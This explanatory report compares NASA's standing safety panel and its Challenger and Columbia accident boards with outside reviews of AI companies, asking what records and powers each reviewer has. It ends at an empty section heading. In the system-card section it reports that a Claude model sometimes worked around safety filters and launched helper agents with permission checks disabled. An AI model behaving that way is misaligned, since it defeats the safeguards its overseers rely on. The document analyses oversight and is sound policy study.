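# Standing safety panels and post-accident investigation boards in spaceflight and AI

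## Standing panels, accident boards and what access to records means

Two main kinds of outside body examine the safety of a dangerous technology. Standing panels review an organisation year after year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Investigation boards are formed after an accident to work out why it happened, and then disband. American spaceflight has used both for decades, and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to let a few outsiders examine their work. How much any of these outsiders learn depends heavily on which records they can see and who sets the terms of access.

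Three accidents dominate the safety history of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the US civil space agency. On 27 January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed the three astronauts inside during a test on the launch pad. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because a booster failed, killing all seven people aboard. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, also killing all seven people aboard. NASA traces that accident to a piece of foam that fell from the external fuel tank during launch and opened a hole in one wing.

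### Three kinds of outside body

Congress responded to the Apollo 1 fire by creating a standing panel, a permanent outside group that reviews an organisation's safety whether or not anything has gone wrong. According to NASA's page on the panel's duties, *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*, members hold fact-finding sessions at NASA centres and contractors' sites every year and publish an annual report. They advise NASA and Congress, neither of which has to follow the advice.

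An accident board is a temporary body created to find the causes of a single failure. NASA activated the Columbia Accident Investigation Board about ninety minutes after losing contact with the shuttle. The board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that 13 members, more than 120 staff and some 400 NASA engineers worked for nearly seven months, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and conducting over 200 formal interviews.

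Aviation relies on a permanent agency to investigate accidents. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the departments that run or regulate transport. The U.S. Air Force's *Participation in Military or Civil Aircraft or Space Safety Investigations* (2019), a pamphlet that compares the NTSB's methods with those of NASA and the military, describes the NTSB as responsible for investigating every civil aircraft accident in the country, with first claim on the evidence when other agencies also investigate. Most of this work starts only after an accident, but the staff, laboratories and legal powers are already in place, whereas the Columbia board spent part of its first weeks rewriting its own charter.

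### What a release decision leaves behind

The closest equivalent in AI to a launch decision is a company's decision to release a model to the public or to its own staff. This is seldom a simple yes or no. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work instead of releasing it to the general public. In September it released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 for anyone and, with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic also ran a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before its own staff could use it, to check that the model would not damage internal systems.

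The most visible record of such decisions is the system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research institute Simula, defines a system card as a technical report on how a company developed, evaluated and deployed an AI system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models is more than 200 pages long, but it is a summary written by the company, which ran most of the tests itself. The full test results behind the published scores include runs that the card leaves out.

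Records can also include transcripts, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes as logs of an AI agent's activity on a task. A transcript contains the instruction the agent received, the model's commentary and reasoning, the software tools it called and what those tools returned. Having the transcript and not just a summary can matter a great deal. Anthropic's card reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and, very rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. The company puts these cases at fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judges that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Readers of the card have to take that judgement on trust unless they can also read the transcripts and form their own.

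Risk reports set out a company's argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic publishes these reports, with some passages redacted, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. They record changes in the company's judgment that test scores alone would not reveal. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

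Training data is another kind of record and includes the text a model learned from and the practice tasks on which it earned rewards. In its own review of this data for the September models, Anthropic looked for lying and for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended.

Staff messages, the last kind of record, include the emails, chat threads and meeting notes in which people argue about whether a model is ready. Companies are least likely to publish these, but they may be the records an investigator needs most. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's history, budget and culture as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident, and evidence of such causes tends to appear in messages between staff.

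### Six questions about access

Access to records is the right or permission to see an organisation's documents, data and staff. It is compulsory if the organisation cannot lawfully refuse, and voluntary if the organisation grants it on its own terms and can withdraw it. That distinction is too coarse to compare real bodies, since two investigators with the same legal standing can see very different things. Six questions give a better description:

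1. Who chooses the documents?
2. Can anyone punish a refusal?
3. Can the investigator interview staff, and with what protection?
4. Can the investigator test the hardware or run the model?
5. Who controls publication?
6. When does the right begin?

By law, NASA's standing panel reviews the safety studies and operations plans "referred to it", so on paper others choose much of what it reviews, although its members gather a good deal more on their visits. The Columbia board chose what to request. In *The Investigation* (2003), an appendix on its methods, the board counted more than 600 written requests to NASA. A board member had to sign each request, and the same member then either signed off NASA's answer as satisfactory or sent the request again.

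A request for records has force only if refusing it has consequences. Straus and Wolanin (2022), in *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions*, found that most temporary commissions gathering information for Congress have a right to request it from federal agencies but cannot enforce that right. Congress told one commission, on wartime contracting, to notify the relevant committees whenever it failed to obtain documents, which at least made a refusal embarrassing.

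A subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, goes further because a court can enforce it. Under the law that set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009, a federal court could order a reluctant witness to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt of court. Some subpoena powers are narrower. Congress let a commission on gambling demand documents but not testimony, partly because it feared the commission would stage a public spectacle.

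Congress has rarely granted subpoena power to advisory commissions. Straus and Wolanin identified only 12 congressional advisory commissions that had received it since 1989. Those that had it seem to have used it little. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 issued three subpoenas to government bodies and settled all three disputes without going to court, and the financial crisis commission reported that the vast majority of companies and individuals cooperated voluntarily. These accounts don't show how much of that cooperation came from the threat of a subpoena and how much from ordinary goodwill.

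Interviews raise a different problem, because witnesses may fear dismissal or prosecution. The NTSB can compel people to give statements, though not to incriminate themselves. Witnesses may bring a lawyer, and relevant parts of their statements go into the public record. NASA and the US military instead use witness privilege, a promise that statements made to safety investigators will stay confidential. The Columbia board took its privileged statements without an oath and gave only its 13 members and a few staff access to them. Its chairman, Harold Gehman, told Spaceflight Now (*No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public*, 2003) that if a witness described a meeting as a sham, the board would corroborate the claim elsewhere and publish what it had corroborated.

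Privilege prevents outsiders from checking the testimony behind a finding, but it does not exclude everyone. SpaceNews' *Agreement Reached With Gehman Board* (2003) reproduced letters in which the leaders of the House Science Committee insisted that Congress had a right to everything the board held, then accepted a compromise. The committee's chairman and senior minority member could read about 200 confidential interviews, let other members read them, and each name up to four staff to do the same. They could take handwritten notes but could not release anything that would identify a witness. The NTSB's method can reach people who would rather not talk, while the Columbia board's suits people who would talk if they felt safe, and it is hard to say in general which yields more.

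Documents and interviews give investigators the organisation's account of its technology, and testing lets them check that account. The Columbia board had a team of technical experts who advised when NASA's analysis needed independent checking and ran separate tests where necessary. The equivalent for AI is running the model, and the choice of version affects what investigators can learn. Anthropic makes several versions during training, including a "helpful-only" one without safeguards. An outsider who tests only the public product may learn more about its filters than about the underlying model. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed four companies in early 2026, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also drew on non-public information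 about how the companies used and monitored AI internally.

That pilot divided control of publication between METR and the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave the exercise silently before approving any disclosure. For its own report on the risks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to show some external reviewers the redacted passages and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. An accident board has more freedom to publish. The Columbia board resolved to give its report to Congress, the White House, NASA, the public and the astronauts' families at the same time, and to let any member publish a dissent.

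A 2005 US law provides for a Human Space Flight Independent Investigation Commission with full subpoena power, but its right to records begins only after an accident. The president must set up the commission within seven days of the loss of a crew member or a crewed US spacecraft, and it does not exist until then. Straus and Wolanin noted in 2022 that no president had yet had cause to appoint it. METR, by contrast, began work with no accident to investigate, but it had only the access that four companies chose to give.

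### Open meetings

American standing panels must also follow rules on public access. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that advise the president or a federal agency and include at least one member from outside the federal government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that such committees may only advise. They must normally announce a meeting at least 15 days ahead, open it to the public, keep detailed minutes and make their records available for inspection. They can close a meeting that might disclose trade secrets, for example, and a gathering held solely for research or fact-finding does not count as a meeting under the rules.

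NASA's standing panel announces its meetings under this act. The Columbia board concluded that the act did not suit a full-time investigation whose members were following the evidence from day to day. The act also exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, and Gehman had decided that board members should be full-time federal employees, largely because of the risk of lawsuits against them. The openness the act requires lets the public watch the adviser, but it may also make an organisation more cautious about what it hands over, though the exemptions for trade secrets and fact-finding reduce that effect.

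### Independence and the power to stop

People often confuse access with independence, the freedom to reach and state a conclusion that the organisation dislikes. METR had deep access by the standards of AI evaluation, yet it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Simula's analysts, by contrast, needed no company's permission to compare system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and judge how transparent and verifiable they were, but they did not set out to evaluate the models directly. The Columbia board wanted both access and independence, and got its charter rewritten to secure its own staff, budget and records.

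A panel or board with access to records may still lack the power to stop a launch or a release. The Columbia board saw more of NASA than almost any outsider before it, but it could only make recommendations. One of them described what a power to stop launches would look like. It called for an engineering authority, independent of the shuttle programme and with no responsibility for schedule or cost, that would verify launch readiness and alone grant waivers, which are formal decisions to fly although a safety requirement is not met. External testers of AI models have no comparable power. Anthropic describes their findings as contributing to its "launch decision-making", but the company still makes the decision.

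### Two invented cases

Suppose an AI company invites an outside observer to every safety meeting for a year. She hears each argument as it happens, long before any harm, and learns what people inside the company disagree about, which is valuable. But she sees only slides, and staff choose what goes on them. She cannot demand the transcripts behind a chart, question the engineer who made it or run the model, so if a slide gives a failure rate of 0.01%, she has no way of knowing what the failures were. A confidentiality agreement also lets the company decide what she may publish. Of the six questions, only the one about timing has a good answer.

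Suppose a model has caused serious harm, and an investigator has a subpoena, a laboratory and full control of his report. He demands all test results for the model, and the company complies to the letter. The evidence that would explain the accident is in transcripts of the company's own staff using the model, which he has not requested because he does not know the company keeps them. He formally chooses the documents, but the way the company files its records has determined what he sees, without anyone refusing him anything.

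So it matters who knows which documents exist, as well as who chooses them. Investigators have found ways to learn what exists. Straus and Wolanin describe how the 11 September commission began its interviews at the bottom of the policymaking "pyramid" so that it would know what to ask the people at the top. The NTSB brings in specialists from the companies whose products or staff were involved, can expel any of them for withholding information, and excludes them all when it determines the cause. The Columbia board relied on hundreds of NASA engineers. All of these methods take time, and the last two depend on help from people with a stake in the findings.

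## NASA's standing safety panel and what it may see

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has reviewed NASA's safety since 1968, through the losses of Challenger and Columbia. It now reviews Artemis, the programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Its members may advise on almost any hazard at the agency, but neither the panel's statute nor its charter lets them demand documents. The panel may have failed because it saw too little, or because NASA did not listen even though the panel had seen enough.

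### The statute and the charter

Congress passed the panel's founding law in August 1967, seven months after the Apollo 1 fire. The law is now section 31101 of the United States Code's *Chapter 311—Safety* (2010). It allows the NASA Administrator to appoint up to nine members for six-year terms, no more than four of whom may work for NASA. The members choose their own chair.

Members review the studies and plans "referred to" the panel. They also advise the Administrator and Congress on hazards, the adequacy of safety standards, and how management and culture affect safety, and do any other task the Administrator requests. The duty to advise does not depend on a referral, so the panel can take up a hazard that NASA has never mentioned. But the law does not require NASA to share its papers on that hazard, and it gives the panel no power to summon witnesses or inspect sites.

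NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* sets out the panel's practical arrangements but gives it no further power over records. NASA funds the panel at about $700,000 a year, including up to two full-time staff. The Administrator appoints a NASA civil servant as the panel's executive director, who calls every meeting and approves the agenda. The charter lapses after two years unless the Administrator renews it, but NASA expects to keep renewing it because the statute requires the panel to exist.

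These terms leave the panel dependent on the agency it reviews. But the panel reports its findings to Congress as well as to the Administrator, which gives it a channel that NASA does not control. Under its charter, it must report urgent findings immediately.

### How the panel works

Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel visit NASA's sites and hold quarterly public meetings, according to the panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). They talk to managers, employees and contractors, and watch NASA make decisions. Whatever the topic, they ask how NASA discusses risk and settles disagreements about it. They also look for signs that managers dismiss people who raise concerns. Managers often suggest new lines of inquiry, which partly makes up for the panel having no right to documents.

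Panel members normally do no specialised studies or detailed technical analyses. According to NASA, they choose a few hardware and software areas to examine each year and assess the judgements of other review groups inside and outside the agency. Much of their work is therefore reviewing other groups' reviews, which suits a small part-time group but means that a hazard the original reviewers missed has a good chance of getting past the panel too.

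The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel can make formal recommendations to NASA, each of which stays on a published list until the panel closes it. Two recommendations from 2021 are typical in scale. In one, the panel asked NASA for a strategy covering at least the next twenty years, including the workforce it would need and the roles of its commercial partners. In the other, it asked for a "board of directors", including the heads of NASA's centres, to manage risks across the whole agency. Three years later the panel reported substantial progress on both, and on a related request for more unified programme management. NASA had addressed that request by putting its separate Artemis offices under one Moon to Mars Program Office.

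The list of open recommendations is the closest thing the panel has to an enforcement tool. NASA can ignore an item, but Congress and the press can see how long it has been open. The panel seems to have understood this early, since its *Annual Report* for 2002 moved unresolved findings from earlier years from an appendix into the main text.

### Before Challenger

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident examined the panel's work in its 1986 report. The panel began reviewing the shuttle in 1971, and by 1974 its members had decided that looking broadly at programmes and their management gave them more confidence than looking at safety alone. After the first shuttle flight they also studied specific equipment, including the brakes, the landing gear and the nozzles of the solid rocket motors. But the commission found no indication that they had ever examined the design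 of the booster joints, one of which failed on Challenger, or the joints' problems on earlier flights. It concluded that the panel's efforts were "not sufficiently specific and immediate" to prevent the accident.

The commission's account of the panel describes no case in which NASA refused it anything. Information about the problem with the booster joints had barely spread even within NASA. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had records of damaged seals, but nobody there had analysed them for a trend. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 reached the managers in charge of the shuttle programme. The panel learned about NASA largely by talking to managers, so it was unlikely to hear about a problem that those managers had not heard about.

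A right to receive Marshall's problem reports might have helped, but most of the paperwork wrongly listed the joint as having a reliable backup seal, which made the damage look less serious than it was. The panel would also have had to read the reports closely every month, which would have been difficult for nine part-time advisers with a whole agency to cover.

The commission similarly concluded that the panel provided a valuable service but, given the breadth of its activities, could not be expected to find every potential problem. It wanted NASA to add a working-level panel devoted to shuttle operations. NASA had once had a similar group, the Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel, made up mostly of its own staff. That panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 but no longer existed by the time of the accident. The commission thought it might have identified the kinds of problems that destroyed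 Challenger.

### The warnings of 2001 and 2002

On 6 September 2001, before the Columbia accident, the panel's chair, Richard Blomberg, publicly warned a Senate subcommittee that plans and investment did not match the risks of flying an ageing shuttle until 2020 and beyond. He said much of the panel's recent work had focused on this gap (Blomberg 2001, *Statement of Mr. Richard D. Blomberg*). In its March 2002 annual report, the panel made a similar argument about NASA more widely. It considered safety good at the time but in jeopardy without major reforms, according to Foust (2002) in *Report raises concerns about NASA safety*.

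Blomberg's term ended that month, but in April he spoke for the panel once more, telling a House subcommittee that he had "never been as concerned for space shuttle safety". The *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* praises current operations and attributes his alarm to NASA's unrealistically short planning horizon for the shuttle. Managers who expect to retire a vehicle soon will see an expensive safety improvement as poor value, and if they then keep flying the vehicle, it flies without the improvement.

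The subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, heard the warning and told the administration that day "to get its act together in space", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This Time, Space Shuttle Concerns Will Be Heard*. NASA also decided to extend the shuttle's service life, which the panel welcomed because it provided a planning horizon.

The best evidence for the view that the panel was right and went unheeded concerns money. In March 2000 NASA presented Congress with a programme of shuttle safety upgrades. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, with a few exceptions, NASA had deferred the upgrades or never approved them.

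Blomberg's warning is weaker evidence that heeding the panel would have saved Columbia, because he described a growing danger in general terms, and the shuttle broke up because of a particular hazard that was already present. The upgrades the board listed covered engines, tyres, cockpit equipment, booster propellant and the welding of the external tank. None dealt with the tank's foam or the wing that the foam struck. Blomberg had also said that his concern was "not for the present flight", according to SpaceRef's *Spacelift Washington*. Within a week of the accident, he said in NPR's *Prediction of Shuttle Problems Came True* (2003) that he had not expected a disaster so soon.

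### What the Columbia board made of the panel

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave the panel only a few lines in its chapter on the accident's organisational causes. It observed that the panel's support staff were generally full-time NASA employees and offered only faint praise for the panel's independence, saying that it "technically remains an independent oversight body".

The board's one specific criticism of the panel concerned its review of a contract. In 1996 NASA began handing most of the shuttle's day-to-day operation to a single company. The panel reviewed the change that November, as it was taking effect, and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. The board remarked that the panel's "passing grades proved temporary". In 1999, after several close calls, NASA set up a separate team to examine the shuttle's subsystems and maintenance, which found that managers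 were using past success to justify greater risk and that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

The board also wrote that the contract's effects were not immediately apparent, so the panel may have had little to find in 1996. Nobody kept this review from the panel or ignored its result. The panel looked and was reassured, and the danger grew afterwards. More documents or more obedient managers would not necessarily have changed that.

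### The resignations and the 2005 law

All nine members of the panel and its two consultants resigned in September 2003, the month after the board published its report. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote to the Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, that this would give NASA and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission". O'Keefe said in NASA's announcement, carried by SpaceNews, that the agency needed to strengthen a wide range of oversight functions. Flight International reported that the members left after the board and Congress had criticised the panel's lack of influence. The board's chapter on organisational causes contains no such criticism, so that claim depends on the magazine's account.

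O'Keefe signed a new charter on 18 November (NASA, 2003). It cut members' terms from six years to two, allowed reappointment up to a total of six years, and asked for quarterly reports to the Administrator. Shorter terms brought in new people faster but also gave the Administrator more frequent chances to drop a critic. The panel published no annual report for 2003.

Congress rewrote the panel's duties in December 2005. Under the earlier statute, the panel's duty was to advise only the NASA Administrator, although its chairs had testified to Congress. The amended law (*42 USC 2477*) required the panel to advise Congress as well and to report to both every year. It also added management and safety culture to the panel's subjects and required the panel to check whether NASA was carrying out the Columbia board's recommendations. Under the current charter, members' terms are again six years.

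Congress's reform gave the panel a wider subject and a second audience, which is a sensible response if the problem was influence. But it kept the words "referred to it" and gave members no right to see anything they could not see before. The panel's staff has also shrunk, from the three staff-years of work annually that the 2003 charter allowed to a current limit of two full-time posts.

### Artemis and the 22 launches

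In its annual report for 2025, which NASA summarised in February 2026, the panel traced the agency's biggest challenges to connected problems, including its workforce, budgets and buying strategy. It asked NASA to rethink how it acquires human spaceflight systems. After a troubled test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, it also asked the agency to declare mishaps and close calls promptly. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel warned that NASA's staff was heading for its smallest size since 1960 and that commercial service contracts blurred who was accountable for safety.

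The panel also recommended that NASA re-examine Artemis III, then due to be the programme's first Moon landing. It had worried since its 2023 annual report about how many things the mission would attempt for the first time, according to isstracker.pl's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*. In late February 2026 NASA changed the mission, which will now stay in Earth orbit and practise docking with the commercial landers. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reported in October that the mission was on track for mid-2027.

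That is the closest the panel has come in the recent record to getting what it asked for before anyone was hurt. It is unclear how much credit the panel deserves. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said that the agency was "already on the path to implementing change" and that the report added urgency.

The panel's concern shifted to Artemis IV, planned for 2028, when the first landing was moved to that mission. On 22 October 2026 the panel announced that it would open a formal recommendation to re-examine the mission's objectives and possibly the design of the whole system. Smith (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, reported the reasons that Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, gave at the meeting. The two competing landers, from SpaceX and Blue Origin, are new designs that must refuel in space. The fuel depots do not exist, and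 nobody has yet transferred supercold propellant between spacecraft in the way the plan requires. NASA is asking for one uncrewed test landing followed by an engine restart, but not for proof that the lander can take off again and return to lunar orbit, as it would have to do with a crew. The panel wants a detailed plan of ground and flight tests for every objective.

Press coverage concentrated on how many launches it would take to fill SpaceX's lander. Precourt said, "I think the last estimate is around 22 flights." Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied on X that this was "way too high" and that the figure would be "more like 6 to 8". Phelan (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Says a Starship Moon Landing Needs 22 Launches*, noted that former NASA Administrator Michael Griffin had given Congress a range of 10 to 20 the year before. In November, Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches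 SpaceX will need*, still described the number as unknown.

The number of tanker flights depends on how much propellant each tanker delivers and how much boils away while the depot waits for the next one, so launching more slowly raises the total. Small differences in either assumption can change it a lot. Neither Precourt nor Musk is reported to have given the assumptions behind his figure, so the public cannot tell which figure is closer.

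Smith wrote that the panel had "been told" 22 launches. The panel did not calculate the number, and if SpaceX has a newer estimate, the panel has no legal means of obtaining it. As NASA buys more services from companies, more of the relevant records will belong to those companies, and the panel's statute does not mention them. The panel's case does not depend on the number, because even with six launches, the plan would put astronauts on the Moon in a lander that had never taken off from it.

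### Too little access or too little attention?

The argument that the panel was ignored is strongest on subjects it could judge from visits, budgets and conversations. It saw that NASA was spending too little on maintenance and improvements to keep up with the shuttle's ageing, and it told both houses of Congress, but most of the upgrades stalled. The power to demand records would have added little in this case.

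The panel looks less well informed about what was happening inside the shuttle programme. SpaceRef reported that in 2002 the panel praised NASA because safety needs, not schedule pressures, still drove shuttle operations. A year later the Columbia Accident Investigation Board named schedule pressure among the organisational causes of the accident. Some of that pressure may have built up after the panel looked. But the board also described how easily NASA's own account could mislead outsiders. In its first briefings, NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. The board, which had its own interviews and documents to check this claim against, found that it "did not reflect reality". The panel heard similar people describe the same organisation but had far less evidence to check what they said.

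Lack of access probably hindered the panel, although none of the accounts here describes NASA refusing a request. That is weaker evidence of open access than it seems, because an agency that decides which studies to refer seldom needs to refuse one. The panel's size may have mattered just as much. The Columbia board had more than 120 staff for one accident, while the panel has at most two for everything NASA does. Even if NASA had opened every database to the panel in 2002, its members would have needed months and a team of engineers to find the foam problem. The main problem database was also incomplete, since it included only the foam strikes that NASA had formally declared anomalies.

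Lack of access therefore doesn't fully explain why the panel failed. A right to records would have helped most if the panel had also had the staff to read them, and neither would have obliged NASA to act.

### The six questions

NASA's standing safety panel is like a hypothetical observer who attends a company's safety meetings but cannot ask for the data behind a slide. The main difference is that the panel's members write their own report and send it to Congress.

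| Question | Answer for the panel |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the documents? | By law, NASA refers them. In practice members also pick topics and follow leads from staff. |
| Can anyone punish a refusal? | No. The panel can complain publicly and to Congress. |
| Can it interview staff, and with what protection? | It talks to managers, employees, contractors and astronauts who are willing. Neither the statute nor the charter promises them confidentiality. |
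| Can it test the hardware? | It has no laboratory and normally does no detailed technical analysis. |
| Who controls publication? | The panel writes its annual report and sends it to Congress and the Administrator. A NASA official approves its meeting agendas. |
| When does the right begin? | The panel can review and advise at any time, with no accident needed, but it never gains a right to demand records. |

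## The Challenger and Columbia investigations and their powers

NASA's standing safety panel has never had the right to demand documents. The boards that investigated the Challenger and Columbia disasters saw far more of the agency than the panel ever has. Their founding documents suggest that neither board had any legal power to make someone hand over records, although people often attribute their access to subpoena power. The boards relied on instructions from the president or the NASA Administrator, pressure from Congress, and the cooperation of the people they were investigating.

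### How the Rogers Commission began

President Ronald Reagan set up the Challenger commission on 3 February 1986, six days after the accident. Most people call it the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, a former secretary of state and attorney general. In *Remarks Announcing the Establishment of the Presidential Commission* (1986), Reagan asked it to find the probable cause, recommend corrections and report within 120 days.

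Reagan established the commission's legal basis in Executive Order 12546, which he signed the same day. In its only sentence about access to records, the order directed the heads of executive departments and agencies to give the commission whatever information it required, "to the extent permitted by law" (Reagan Library, 1986). This bound NASA, because a president can give such an order to his own subordinates, but it put no duty on Morton Thiokol, the private company that built the boosters. The order set no penalty for refusing. It also made NASA responsible for the commission's funds, facilities and support staff.

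Rogers had no staff or office when he took the job, according to Time's *We Have to Be in Space*. The Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Panel Adopts Aggressive Style in Questioning Witnesses* reported that the commission at first met at NASA headquarters and depended on the agency for all its evidence. NASA officials explained their procedures and described how their own investigation was going. Four Democratic congressmen thought the commission was too relaxed and called for separate hearings.

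The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident changed its approach after a closed session on 10 February, when members learned that the booster joints had a history of trouble and that Thiokol had at first advised against the launch. Five days later Rogers announced that the decision-making process "may have been flawed". He had asked NASA to keep anyone involved in that process off its internal investigating teams. The commission described this as the point when its members moved from overseeing to actively investigating. It recruited 15 experienced investigators from other agencies and the military, moved into its own offices and split into four panels. NASA then reorganised its inquiry to match.

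NASA and its contractors did most of the work of the Challenger investigation, with more than 1,300 NASA employees and 3,100 contractor staff taking part. The commission assembled its own specialists in solid rocket motors to check the tests that NASA and Thiokol ran.

### Looking for the Rogers Commission's subpoena

Executive Order 12546 does not mention subpoenas. Presidential commissions that had subpoena power got it from Congress. Reagan created a commission on organised crime by executive order in 1983, and the Justice Department's *Proposed Legislation to Grant Additional Power to The President's Commission* (1983) advised asking Congress to let the commission issue subpoenas. The department cited several precedents, including the commissions on Pearl Harbor, the assassination of President Kennedy and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Congress granted this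 power in *Public Law 98-368* (1984).

There is no sign of a similar law for the Challenger commission. GovInfo's *CHALLENGER (space shuttle)*, an index of congressional business in 1986, lists bills to give medals to the crew's families, issue stamps and name moons of Uranus after the astronauts, but none to grant subpoena power. The equivalent entry for the organised crime commission, GovInfo's *President's Commission on Organized Crime*, lists three measures on compelling witnesses. When the Senate was considering subpoena power for the commission on the BP oil spill, a briefing paper, *Subpoena Power and the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling Commission* (2010), gave four precedents, which did not include Challenger. This evidence is indirect, since an index can miss a bill and the list of precedents was not exhaustive, but it is consistent, and the commission almost certainly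 had no subpoena power.

Confusion may have arisen because the commission questioned officials in public and under oath. An oath makes lying riskier for witnesses but does not compel them to appear. The Justice Department thought oaths useful for prosecuting perjury and for "creating an air of serious purpose".

### How the Columbia board began

After Challenger, NASA wrote a contingency plan that set out who would investigate the next shuttle accident. The plan reserved seven seats on the board for the holders of particular posts, such as the Air Force's chief of safety and the head of accident investigation at the Federal Aviation Administration. One of the seven, reserved for a NASA manager, was vacant when Columbia was lost, so that day the NASA Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had only to fill that seat and name a chairman. The chairman he chose was Harold Gehman, a retired admiral who had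 helped lead the investigation of the bombing of the warship USS Cole. The board first met the next evening, whereas the Rogers Commission had first met nine days after the Challenger accident.

The plan also protected evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recorded that NASA locked the door of Mission Control while staff copied the flight data and gave statements. The agency impounded hardware, software and data at its own and its contractors' sites, and released them only with Gehman's approval. Without that step, a later right to see the records might have been much less useful.

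But the plan left NASA in charge of investigating itself. Under the original charter, the board would act "in accordance with direction from the NASA Administrator" and report within 60 days, and the board's first support staff were senior NASA officials. On 6 February, 15 House Democrats asked President George W. Bush for a board more like the Rogers Commission, in a letter reproduced in SpaceRef's *Science Democrats Seek Comprehensive and Clearly Independent Accident Review Board* (2003).

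NASA revised the charter three times in under two weeks, first on the day of the letter. On 12 February Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, told a joint hearing of Congress that the charter still did not guarantee the board's independence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Panel Autonomy Avowed*, he wanted it in writing that the board did not have to "march over to NASA headquarters to get approval". O'Keefe amended the charter again that day, removing any requirement for Gehman to coordinate with NASA or wait for its approval, according to a NASA statement carried by SpaceNews. Fox News reported that the final version, on 18 February, gave the board authority over the NASA staff who helped it and dropped the deadline.

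People who were there disagree about how much of this Congress caused. The board said it had proposed a new charter in its first week and that O'Keefe cooperated fully. *The Gehman Board*, a Space Review article by a member of the board's staff, argued that Gehman needed no pressure to widen the inquiry because he already knew that more than a mechanical failure had destroyed Columbia. Both accounts may be right about Gehman, but they do less to explain why O'Keefe made the second change within hours of Congress questioning him.

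On 25 February Gehman asked O'Keefe to remove the shuttle managers responsible for Columbia's flight from the investigation. O'Keefe refused three days later, saying people would see it as prejudging the facts. Bart Gordon, the senior Democrat on the House space subcommittee, said he was astonished. Defense Daily reported that within about a week O'Keefe had agreed to remove the senior managers and keep some mid-level experts. Even under the new charter, Gehman had no legal means to force this, but the letters between them were public and Congress was watching.

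In 1994, nine years before the Columbia accident, Jim Hall, then acting chairman of the NTSB, offered to have his agency lead any future shuttle investigation, a more independent arrangement than NASA's own. He warned that Congress and the public would always see even a well-run NASA board as a NASA board. NASA kept its own plan, and Hall's prediction came true less than a week after the accident.

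The Columbia inquiry was wider than the Challenger inquiry. The Rogers Commission did not think its mandate required a detailed evaluation of the entire shuttle system, but the Columbia board, at Congress's request, reviewed the shuttle programme back to its beginning. One of the board's youngest staff members also persuaded Gehman to bring in social scientists to study NASA's organisation and culture. The figures below for the Challenger inquiry come from the commission and from Physics Today (1986).

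| | Rogers Commission | Columbia board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 13 | 13 |
| Staff | 43 full-time, about 140 part-time specialists | More than 120 |
| Interviews | More than 160 people | More than 200 formal interviews |
| Documents | About 6,300 | More than 30,000 |
| Help from NASA | More than 1,300 employees | Some 400 engineers, with thousands more NASA and contractor staff on debris searches and technical analysis |

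The Columbia board did not have subpoena power either. Its authority came from a charter signed by the NASA Administrator, and its long account of its methods never mentions subpoenas, though it includes details as minor as the software used to draft the report. Gehman told Congress that witnesses gave "voluntary, unsworn statements". In June 2003, while the board was still working, Gordon introduced a bill to give future investigations subpoena power. He would have had little reason to present this as an improvement if Gehman already had that power.

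### Why the civilian members joined NASA's payroll

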